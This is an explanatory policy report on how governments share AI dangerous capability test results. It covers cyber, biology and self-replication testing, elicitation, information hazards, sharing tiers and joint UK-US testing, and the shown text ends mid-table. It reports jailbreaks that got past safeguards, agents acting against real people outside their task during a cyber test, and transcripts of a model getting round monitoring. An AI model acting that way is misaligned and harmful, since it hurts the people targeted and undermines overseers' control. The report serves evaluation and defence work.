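# Sharing Dangerous Capability Evaluation Results Between Governments

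## Why governments want each other's test results

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's computers or producing a dangerous virus. Companies that develop advanced models run these tests on their own products. Since late 2023 a few governments have run them too, sometimes before a model reaches the public. Most governments cannot run them and would like to see the results of those that can. But sharing detailed findings may help an attacker, reveal a state's secrets, or break a promise to the company that lent the model for testing.

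### What the tests measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British science and technology department and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", to test how well AI can carry out cyber attacks. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task on its own with software tools, starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete a 32-step attack. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, in 3 of 10. Nobody was defending the network, so the result applies to small, unguarded companies and is weak evidence about a well-run bank.

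Testers cannot ask a model to help make a biological weapon and then check whether the weapon works, so they use substitutes such as uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a study in which non-experts were asked to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Writing a feasible protocol does not show that someone could carry it out in a laboratory. Testers also have not settled how best to run such studies, and NIST, the US standards agency, is taking comments on draft practices for measuring uplift until 22 February 2027.

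Autonomy tests measure whether a model can act for long periods without human direction, in ways that could weaken human control over it. AISI has models attempt simplified versions of self-replication, which means setting up copies of themselves on other computers. Success rates on these tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI had not seen a model try to replicate itself without being prompted.

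All of these figures depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Testers may prompt the model to plan in steps, give it a command line, let it try many times and keep the best attempt, or train it further on similar problems. They may also have to get past the developer's safeguards, because a determined attacker would try to do the same. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

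Test results depend even on how much computing testers allow per attempt. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *More compute, more capability* measures this computing budget in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. No model could finish the test "The Last Ones" with a budget under 30 million tokens. AISI thinks the test would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on its cyber tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised that estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

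A government that received only the two-hour figure from a partner would underestimate the model by a factor of seven, even though neither side had miscalculated. A low score may reflect a weak model or a test that made little effort to draw out its abilities. Conversely, testers who tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score will overstate what the model can do. A recipient therefore needs to know how the test was done before it can use the score, but this is often the information the sender least wants to share.

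### Who runs them

Developers test their own models, but they have an interest in the outcome, which is one reason for governments to test as well. The other is that state-backed evaluators can test with national security information that an outside firm would not have, as the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* points out.

AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time of its trends report. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It has since been renamed again, and its current official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its jobs as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.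 It works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and some assessments. Testing in the United States is therefore spread across bodies with very different secrecy practices.

Beyond these two there is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which runs joint testing exercises and was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its ten members are Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Kenya, France and the European Union (AI Security Institute, 2026). The EU's AI Office is a regulator that can request information from developers and penalise them, while AISI and CAISI rely on agreement.

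Very few of the ten get early access, which allows pre-deployment testing (testing a model before its developer releases it). Most of the leading developers are American, and they decide who gets access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that even AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model. AISI relies on companies' goodwill, and in autumn 2026 it lost its early access for 17 days after the White House asked American companies to let US agencies finish their own reviews first.

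Capacity also limits which governments can benefit from early access to a model, since access is of little use to a body that cannot test quickly. AISI estimated in 2024 that a light round of automated tests took one to two weeks from start to report, and that deeper work with outside experts could take several weeks more. A state that wants to help a developer before a launch needs staff and software already in place, and few states have them.

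### The case for sharing

Once a company puts a model on the internet, people in most of the world can use it, whichever government tested it. If the company also releases the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download a copy and the company can't recall it. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A finding about a closed model today is therefore also a fair forecast of what anyone will be able to download within a year. Other governments can use that forecast to prepare, but it loses much of its value if it reaches them three months after the model's release.

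An attacker in one country can use a model from a second against victims in a third, so one government's test results can matter to others. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, list autonomous cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats among the risks "to which no country is immune". Britain has a fairly concrete use for such results. AISI tracks how fast models' cyber abilities are growing, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, uses that kind of knowledge to advise businesses. A country without access to such results has to rely on whatever the developer chooses to publish.

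Many countries lack the money and experts to build their own institute, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy site. Institutes compete for staff with very rich companies, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) opened an office in San Francisco partly to hire there. AISI spent two years building its testing software and has since published a playbook, with links to open-source code, so that others can copy the design. This lowers the cost of starting an institute, though software is only part of that cost.

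Testing is also dangerous. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, during one of its cyber evaluations, agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it resumed most of the work after tightening control of internet access, monitoring runs live and reviewing how it designs the tests. This took several teams and help from the National Cyber Security Centre. That one of the best-staffed institutes in the world needed all this is a good argument for letting a few capable bodies run the riskiest tests and send the results to the others.

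*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that institutes can save time, staff and money by coordinating to avoid duplicate research. The argument is sound, but a second round of testing can still be useful. Because elicitation matters so much, a second team with different methods may well find an ability that the first team missed, and AISI itself has argued that the science improves when more parties test. Effort is wasted when the second team unknowingly repeats the first team's steps. To avoid that, the second team needs to see what the first one tried, so governments need to share their methods as well as their scores.

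### What holds it back

The most obvious obstacle to sharing results is hazardous information, meaning true information that would help someone cause serious harm. Some of it is in the model's output, such as a working laboratory protocol or attack code, and some is in the test method. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on what the two institutes might pass to the Network, says that sharing detailed methods would let more institutes run evaluations, but that a leak could help malicious actors draw out the abilities the tests look for. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks from its public reports for the same reason. Each new recipient adds another place the material could leak from, and Adan and colleagues note that additional member countries might have weaker cybersecurity.

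Sharing test results can also expose a state's own secrets, even when the finding would be useless to a criminal. These secrets include what the state can do, what it fears and what it has left undefended. A cyber test that a government's best hackers helped to write reveals something about how they work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives cyber-offensive capability as its example of a subject on which joint evaluation may require governments to share sensitive information. The choice of tests also reveals what a state fears. AISI has said that detailed risk modelling, in which testers work out how an ability could lead to real harm, often needs highly sensitive information about particular threat actors.

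Undefended systems may be the most pressing of these worries. If a test shows that a model can break into a common type of control system, the result also reveals the state's own weak points until those systems are repaired. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reports that, according to an administration official, the United States made the autumn 2026 request to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. Britain is one of the closest US allies, so trust alone does not remove this obstacle. Adan and colleagues suggest sharing methods for national security tests only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence and have suitably secure facilities, which would probably exclude some members of the Network.

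The last concern is commercial confidentiality. A company that hands over an unreleased model reveals the model's strengths, the weaknesses in its safeguards and perhaps some of its design. It may accept that risk with one institute but not with ten. Adan and colleagues expect companies to be less willing to sign voluntary agreements if they know the results will be passed on. According to the 2025 paper on the UK and US institutes, the danger is lower once the model is on sale, but sharing some results without the developer's agreement could still damage the relationship. Where access depends on goodwill, an institute that shares too freely may lose access to later models. CAISI has a further reason for caution, because its official tasks include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and one of its partners in the Network is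 a regulator.

Governments seldom share a finding in full because no single solution removes all these obstacles. A developer can consent to disclosure, and a government can decide to trust a partner with a secret, but dangerous instructions are unsafe to circulate even with permission. Removing the instructions does not protect a company whose unreleased product can still be recognised from its score.

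Governments already share parts of their findings. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that AISI uses its results in its daily dealings with companies, national security partners and international counterparts. A 2025 paper by Adan and colleagues counts testing software, evaluation standards and definitions of an AI incident as safe to share widely. It puts detailed methods, forecasts of future abilities and the results of pre-deployment tests, even after the model's release, in a "gray area". Most of what other governments want falls in this gray area, so they and the testers have to work out which parts of a finding can be shared, with whom, and through which channel.

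## What an evaluation result gives away at each level of detail

Testers can share a finding at four levels of detail. The verdict is whether the model crossed a threshold. The score is the number they measured, such as the share of tasks the model completed. The method is how they ran the test, including the tasks, the computing budget and the elicitation. The artefact is what the model produced during the test, such as working attack code or a laboratory protocol.

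The same level of detail can be very useful to one reader and almost useless to another. A defender wants to know what to prepare for and how soon, while an attacker wants to know which tool works and how to use it. A rival state may care about neither and mainly want to learn how far ahead the other side is.

### Verdicts

In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, because its results in preliminary tests were so strong. On OpenAI's scale, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower level, "High".

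A defender can act on that without seeing any scores. OpenAI delayed the release. Days later, it offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol so that companies could prepare for autonomous attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

But a verdict gives little guidance on what needs fixing. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced AI could transform cyber attack and defence within months. Three months later, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the nature of this transformation was still unclear. A hospital that reads such a warning learns that it should act quickly, but not which defences to improve.

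Verdicts also lose their qualifications as people repeat them. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability, but Axios reported that it had "reached critical hacking abilities". A government that hears a verdict second-hand therefore also needs to know how the threshold is defined and how confident the tester was.

Even a result that reveals little may help an attacker. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper sorts these hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a data hazard. A general idea can create an idea hazard even without details, because a capable developer may work out the rest. Demonstrating that something is possible, as with the atomic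 bomb, can also make it more likely that someone else will succeed.

A verdict that a model has a dangerous capability can also help attackers. Someone who gave up after failing with an older model now has a reason to try again and knows which model to use. It can create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, the added risk from drawing attention to a potent idea that is already public. Attackers have many possible ways to do harm and must search for the effective ones, so a government that names its greatest worry shortens their search.

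The harm from disclosing a verdict depends on what attackers already believe and how specific the verdict is. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. That finding could save a criminal some trial and error, but the model had been on sale for a week, and anyone could have learned the same by asking it to attempt such operations. Moonshot also planned to release the weights within days, so defenders had more to gain from the news than attackers did. Disclosing that a model can help with one particular pathogen would be far harder to justify, because it would narrow an attacker's search much more and nobody could check it as easily.

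Withholding a result can also give information away. Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. If an institute publishes a verdict on every major model except one, readers will guess why.

### Scores

Defenders can use scores to plan. The assessment of Kimi K3 used "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. The two institutes also ran ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks based on flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe outcome, in which the attacker can run any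 program on the target, on any task, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

A defender can work out from these figures that a model anyone would soon be able to download could occasionally take over a small, unguarded network (Kimi K3 did so in one of ten attempts), but was still weak at writing the worst kind of exploit. The verdict alone, "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models", would have been much less useful for deciding what to do first.

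The attacker learns mainly which model to choose and how much to spend. AISI's spring 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview include a curve of progress against tokens, which was still rising at 100 million tokens. Willison (2026), a software and AI blogger, relays Drew Breunig's conclusion from it that to secure a system, its owner must use more tokens to find flaws than attackers will use to exploit them. Breunig meant this as advice to defenders, but an attacker can use the same curve to set a budget.

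Rival states probably gain the most from scores. Bostrom calls information that strengthens an actual or potential enemy an "enemy hazard", and information that strengthens competitors who mean no harm a "competitiveness hazard". The Kimi K3 assessment has a chart that plots the best American and Chinese models over time, on a scale where 400 points stand for a tenfold rise in the odds of solving a task. Planners in both Beijing and Washington can read the size of the gap from it. The two institutes published it anyway. A chart that shows one's own side in the lead does little harm to its publisher and may even be good publicity.

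Repeated scores can reveal how quickly a developer improves a model between releases. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones", one of the AI Security Institute's two simulated networks, in 3 of 10 attempts, but could not finish the other, "Cooling Tower". A few weeks later, the institute tested a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" twice as often and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. A competitor can use these two results to estimate Anthropic's pace, which the company may well prefer to keep private.

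Such estimates are rough. Kimi K3's overall rating has a wider margin of error than the others because it rests on ExploitBench alone. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's researchers have warned against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure. A state that based its policy on one leaked score could easily be wrong by several months in either direction.

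### Methods and artefacts

A recipient cannot interpret a score without the method, but a full account of the elicitation could also guide attackers, as Lara Thurnherr of King's College London warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*. Governments can share part of the method, however. For example, The Decoder, a news site, described AISI's main set of cyber tests as 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, with the advanced ones covering subjects such as reverse engineering, cryptographic attacks and unpacking disguised malware. It also named the two security companies that helped build them, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. A foreign institute can use this outline to see which skills the tests cover and which they miss. The outline is of almost no use to an attacker, because any course on computer security covers the same subjects. The danger is in sharing the exact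 prompts, tools and settings that made the difference between failure and success.

Leaked tasks can also do damage even without an attacker. If a developer trains a model on them, even by accident, the model's score rises but its real ability doesn't, and the institute has to write new tasks. Sharing methods very widely also reduces the benefit of having a second team take a fresh approach, a danger Thurnherr calls a research "monoculture".

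Artefacts are the most dangerous thing to pass on, and most recipients have little use for them. Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular is disclosing them to the parties concerned but describes them publicly only in general terms, because some may remain in systems that people use. The software's maker needs the artefact to repair the flaw, but a foreign government mostly needs to know that a repair is coming and that it should install it quickly.

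The argument for sharing artefacts more widely is that, without them, a recipient has to take the sender's word that the exploit worked or the protocol was feasible. That may be enough between close partners, but it is much harder to accept from a government that has an interest in making a foreign company's model look dangerous or its own look safe.

### What AISI published about Claude Mythos Preview

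AISI's April 2026 post *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* shows how a government institute divides up a finding for the public.

| Level | What the post contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access; AISI cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones | Any formal danger threshold |
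| Score | 73% success on expert-level tasks; "The Last Ones" finished in 3 of 10 attempts; an average of 22 of 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model | Results for individual tasks |
| Method | Types of test, number of runs, token budgets, defences missing from the simulated network | The tasks, prompts and tools |
| Artefact | Nothing | Transcripts and attack code |

The most useful part of the post may be its account of the test's weaknesses. Besides the lack of defenders, AISI notes that the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The model failed on "Cooling Tower", which imitates a site with industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Without that detail, a power company might have concluded that its control systems were safe. Such caveats are part of the method, so a sender who withholds the method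 for safety will often withhold them too, even though they help defenders a great deal and attackers hardly at all.

Another institute could not repeat the test from this post alone, although AISI had described the simulated network in more detail in a separate paper. The post also does not show how hard AISI tried to draw out the model's abilities. But AISI wrote that it expected better results with a larger token budget, so other governments can at least treat the scores as a minimum.

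By December 2026 AISI was publishing more. It had built a harder simulated network, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title succeeded in every run they completed, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the accompanying technical report, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), lists the protections that the testers switched on and off and describes in general terms how the models experimented and built their own tools. The technical report also gives the length and cost of the median run, which were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

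Those prices would interest a criminal, but they apply to models whose safeguards the testers had disabled. The network also had no security staff to respond to an intrusion, lacked the most recent software updates and had a configuration mistake that gave the models a better start than AISI intended. The company in the test is fictional, so a map of its network would not help anyone break into a real one. But techniques that a model invents against ordinary commercial software would work elsewhere, so a careful publisher has to start withholding details at around that point.

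Alongside the results, the National Cyber Security Centre published a shorter version for managers, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns all organisations that AI progress has changed the risks they face. Researchers, security teams and company boards could each choose a level of detail they could use.

### How long the danger lasts in cyber, biology and autonomy

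AISI could be this open partly because cyber findings become less sensitive over time. Once the maker of a program fixes a flaw and users install the fix, the exploit loses most of its usefulness, and the tester can publish details that would have been reckless to release a few months earlier. Anyone can study the 41 ExploitBench flaws, for example, so the two institutes could report results on them without exposing anything new. Some danger remains, because general techniques stay useful longer than exploits for single flaws and some owners never install updates.

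Biological findings stay dangerous for longer because human bodies can't be patched like software, and vaccines take time to develop and longer to reach everyone. A protocol that a model wrote two years ago is about as dangerous today, even if the developer has since withdrawn the model. This is why AISI could publish the odds ratio from its study of non-experts writing virus protocols, but would have had no good reason to publish the protocols. Biological findings need much heavier redaction before they leave the institute for the same reason. Even naming a particular pathogen in a verdict can do lasting harm.

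An autonomy score, such as a success rate on self-replication tasks or the number of hours a model can work alone, is of little use to a criminal because it contains no instructions. Transcripts in which a model gets round its monitoring are an exception, and testers should handle them as artefacts. But a rival state can learn from the score itself how close a developer is to systems that could do long stretches of skilled work, including AI research, without supervision. METR, a nonprofit research group, publishes such measurements for software engineering, and in spring 2026 it estimated that they had doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024. Any government can follow this trend for released models, but a score for an unreleased model would show a rival more recent progress that it could not measure itself.

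Knowing the size of the gap may also change how hard the rival tries to close it. Bostrom suggests that secrets may leak faster as a technological lead grows, perhaps because nobody can keep more than about one generation of weapons hidden. If that holds for AI, a home state is least likely to keep secret the findings it most wants to protect, which are those about the most advanced models.

### Thurnherr's three tiers

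The age of a finding is central to the most detailed public proposal on what institutes should share with one another. For any information that would be useful to share, Thurnherr asks whether it could contain sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or raise national security risks. If the answer to both is no, the institute should share it with the whole Network by default. If the answer to either is yes, the institute should hold it back for now, though it may still share it with a trusted ally. If the answers are unclear, the institute should decide case by case.

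The default group, which she calls "No Brainers", includes lessons on how to build an institute and standards for managing risk. The "High Trust" group includes model weights, access to unreleased models and detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. Results from pre-release tests are High Trust if the institute shares them before the model's release, and fall in the "Gray Area" of case-by-case decisions if it shares them afterwards.

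Leaking the same evaluation result would do more damage before a model's release than after it. Before release, a competitor could learn what is coming, and the developer might stop cooperating with an institute that has no power to compel it. A rival state could also use the result to erode the technological lead of Britain or the United States. After release, customers and competitors can test the product themselves, so a leak reveals less, and detailed results stay in the Gray Area only because the developer might object.

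The weakness of this scheme is that a result also becomes less valuable to its recipients on the day of release. A government that wants to warn its hospitals and banks needs the result before then, when the framework would withhold it from most governments. The events of June to October 2026 support her caution, since the United States made even Britain wait for unreleased models. But they also show that a verdict can safely be shared early, as when OpenAI published its own on Astra.

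That suggests the framework should sort by level of detail as well as by date. Thurnherr acknowledges that her categories are broad, and writes that future work should split them and that results on some topics may be much more sensitive than others. A verdict on an unreleased model can be fairly harmless, while a biological artefact from a model that has been on sale for a year is not. A reader who applied her two questions would identify the artefact as sensitive, since its leak would plainly raise security risks, but one who only looked up "post-deployment evaluation results" in her lists would find it in the Gray Area. She also expects the ranking to change if institutes gain legal power to demand information, because they would then depend less on companies' goodwill.

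### How the risk grows with each recipient

Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly the risk of a leak adds up as the number of recipients grows. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the finding in a given year, and that the recipients leak independently of one another. Each then keeps the secret with probability 0.98, and all *n* of them keep it with probability 0.98^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is

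1 − 0.98^*n*

This comes to about 8% a year if one Five Eyes member tells the other four, and about 17% if one member of the Network tells the other nine.

The risk of a leak depends as much on how long information must stay secret as on how many recipients have it. With nine recipients, a software flaw that must stay secret for only three months has about a 4% chance of leaking, while a biological method that must stay secret for five years has a 60% chance.

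Assuming that leaks are independent is weak, and it can make the estimated risk too high or too low. If all nine recipients read the finding on one shared system, and the only danger is a break-in to that system, the risk is 2% rather than 17%. Underestimating the risk is more worrying. A hostile intelligence service that hears of a valuable finding will try every recipient, so their chances of a leak rise together. If each chance rises to 5%, the chance of at least one leak among the nine is 37%.

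Some recipients are also less careful than others. If eight of the nine each have a 2% chance of leaking the finding and the last has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 23%, and that one recipient adds more risk than any four of the others. The sender may not even know the true value of *n*, because a recipient that forwards the finding to three of its own ministries adds readers the sender didn't count.

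## Joint testing by national institutes

Institutes can avoid some of the difficulty of sharing a finding by producing it together. When two institutes test the same model at the same time, each can see the other's methods and doesn't have to interpret a score without knowing how it was produced. Britain and the United States have published two such tests of American models before their release. The Network has run three larger exercises, mostly on open-weight models.

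### Setting up a two-country test

On 1 April 2024 Britain's technology secretary and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding. The ministerial statement *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) describes the aim as an "interoperable programme of work" for the two countries' AI institutes, which their governments had announced five months earlier. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised exchanges of information and expert staff. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *UK and US Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* (2024), noted a plan for at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* adds that the two institutes would share access to models.

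The memorandum could not give either institute a model to test, because the models belong to companies. AISI had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024. The US institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI by early September, and it planned to work with AISI on safety feedback to both companies, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The companies therefore knew from the start that a second government would be involved. If each institute gets the model from its developer, neither has to pass on anything the company gave it in confidence. But only governments with such agreements can take part.

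The developer then opens the model to both institutes for a limited time. The technical report on the first joint test, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) ("US AISI" was CAISI's abbreviation at the time), describes how the testers used it:

1. They ran draft versions of their tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results, looking for faults that made the model seem weaker than it was.
2. They corrected the prompts and the test environments.
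3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results and wrote the report. At this stage they still found a few bugs in the tasks.

The institutes agreed on subjects, such as biology and cyber, and each ran its own tests. This takes more work than splitting the subjects between them, but it gives them two independent measurements of the same ability, which is valuable because test results depend heavily on elicitation.

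Shared software helps testers check each other's work. AISI writes its tests in Inspect, a framework it released as open source in April 2024. Inspect handles the prompts, the tools and the grading, and it keeps logs that a partner can read step by step. In the first joint test, the two institutes also used the same basic design for their agents. The testing program sends the model a task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model reasons in writing and proposes a command. The program runs that command in a sealed virtual environment, adds the output to the record and repeats the cycle.

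Before the model's release, the institutes gave their first findings to the developer. Afterwards they published a joint report, with a shared introduction to each subject and separate sections on what each institute did and found.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. Four weeks later, US AISI and UK AISI published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which covers their tests of biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards (the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests). OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on 18 December, covering the same subjects except safeguards.

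For comparison, the testers also ran older models, which they called reference models. For Sonnet, these were its earlier version and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. For o1, they were the same three plus the upgraded Sonnet.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice"-level tasks from a set of 47 cyber challenges, 32 of them private | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
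| US: improving a machine-learning model (100% is the best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In cyber testing, o1 beat every reference model on the American tasks but scored ten percentage points below the best of them on the British ones. The tasks were different, and much of o1's American lead came from three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. The small number of tasks also makes such comparisons uncertain. On a set of 40 tasks, Sonnet's 32.5% and the best reference model's 35% differ by only one task, 13 solved compared with 14. The standard error, which the institutes used to measure uncertainty, is about 7 percentage points for scores like these.

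The two reports cover the same four older models, but the best scores among them differ. On the British apprentice-level tasks, the best of the four in November was the upgraded Sonnet, with 36%. In December, the best of the four scored 46% on a set of challenges of the same size and make-up. On the American machine-learning tasks, the best score fell from 57% to 49%. Real progress can't explain either change. Chance might, or changes to the tasks, prompts or agents, or small differences between the pre-release Sonnet that the institutes tested and the released version. A foreign government with only the headline scores could not tell which.

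The reports contain only American results for biology because AISI chose not to publish its own. The US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research that comes with scores from PhD-level experts. Without tools, Sonnet did significantly worse than the experts in every category tested except questions about tables in research papers. With bioinformatics software, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. AISI may well have shown its unpublished results to its American partner, since the two worked together on interpretation. Everyone else, including the rest of the Network, saw only the biology results from the public question set.

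The US institute tested Sonnet's safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into answering a harmful request), and most of them worked. AISI also used private jailbreaks and could routinely get round the safeguards. The institutes cautioned that countries, including their own two, differ on what counts as a harmful request. That makes safeguard scores harder to compare between countries than cyber scores, which depend on whether a program breaks in.

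Both reports describe the limits of their tests. The testers had tuned their agents mainly for the two Sonnet models, which suited a cautious estimate of whether the new model was more dangerous than the old ones but made the comparison with OpenAI's models unreliable. They also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a patient attacker might get more out of the model. The version of o1 they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They built a workaround and made no claims about other versions. They also warned readers not to take the Sonnet results as a sign that the model was safe or unsafe to release.

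The National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US institute test o1 in cyber, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped in biology. This shows that agencies that hold secrets can contribute to a joint test whose report is public. At first, OpenAI's own safety report, the *o1 System Card* (2024), mentioned that the two institutes had tested the model but left out the results.

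Neither model seems to have alarmed the testers. They found that o1 performed about as well as the older models except in cryptography, and that Sonnet's gains were modest. The joint report has so far contained results that neither government minded publishing, and nobody outside the two institutes knows how they would handle an alarming one.

### British and American testing since 2024

The two institutes kept working together in 2025, but on security flaws rather than dangerous capabilities. NIST (2025) reported that CAISI, in partnership with AISI, had helped OpenAI and Anthropic identify security problems in their AI systems. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* described previously undiscovered vulnerabilities and attack techniques. Both companies then published the improvements they had made. A product flaw is easier to share than a finding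 about dangerous capabilities because the developer can fix the flaw and wants to.

UK AISI's posts between December 2024 and the end of October 2026 include one more joint test of capability, the July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI may have run others in private. CAISI had tested an earlier model from the same Chinese company, Kimi K2 Thinking, under its own name. Kimi K3 was already on sale, so the institutes didn't need early access from its maker, but the way the model was hosted limited them to a small set of tests. Comparing it with closed US models also required help from American developers, because the institutes used versions with safeguards switched off, which the public can't use.

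The institutes have published separately on the strongest American models. AISI published the 2026 evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on its own. Each institute has also made its own deals with developers. AISI signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. That same spring, CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated its older ones to reflect orders from the commerce secretary, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. The US now has less need of a partner to get models, and the White House's September 2026 request, which Kelly (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, put US agencies ahead of AISI in the queue for them.

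The UK and US institutes have published only two reports on their joint tests of unreleased models, both in late 2024, when such models were much weaker. They have since written a joint paper on how to analyse test logs, and in October 2026 UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) still named the American centre, under its newest name, as a partner. Britain also agreed with Australia in May 2026 to share research findings, and issued a joint statement with Germany in June.

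### The Network's three exercises

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding it. Its members have tested models together three times.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | US role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | Led, with Britain and Singapore |
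| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Safety questions in ten languages; cyber tasks | Gave input and analysis |
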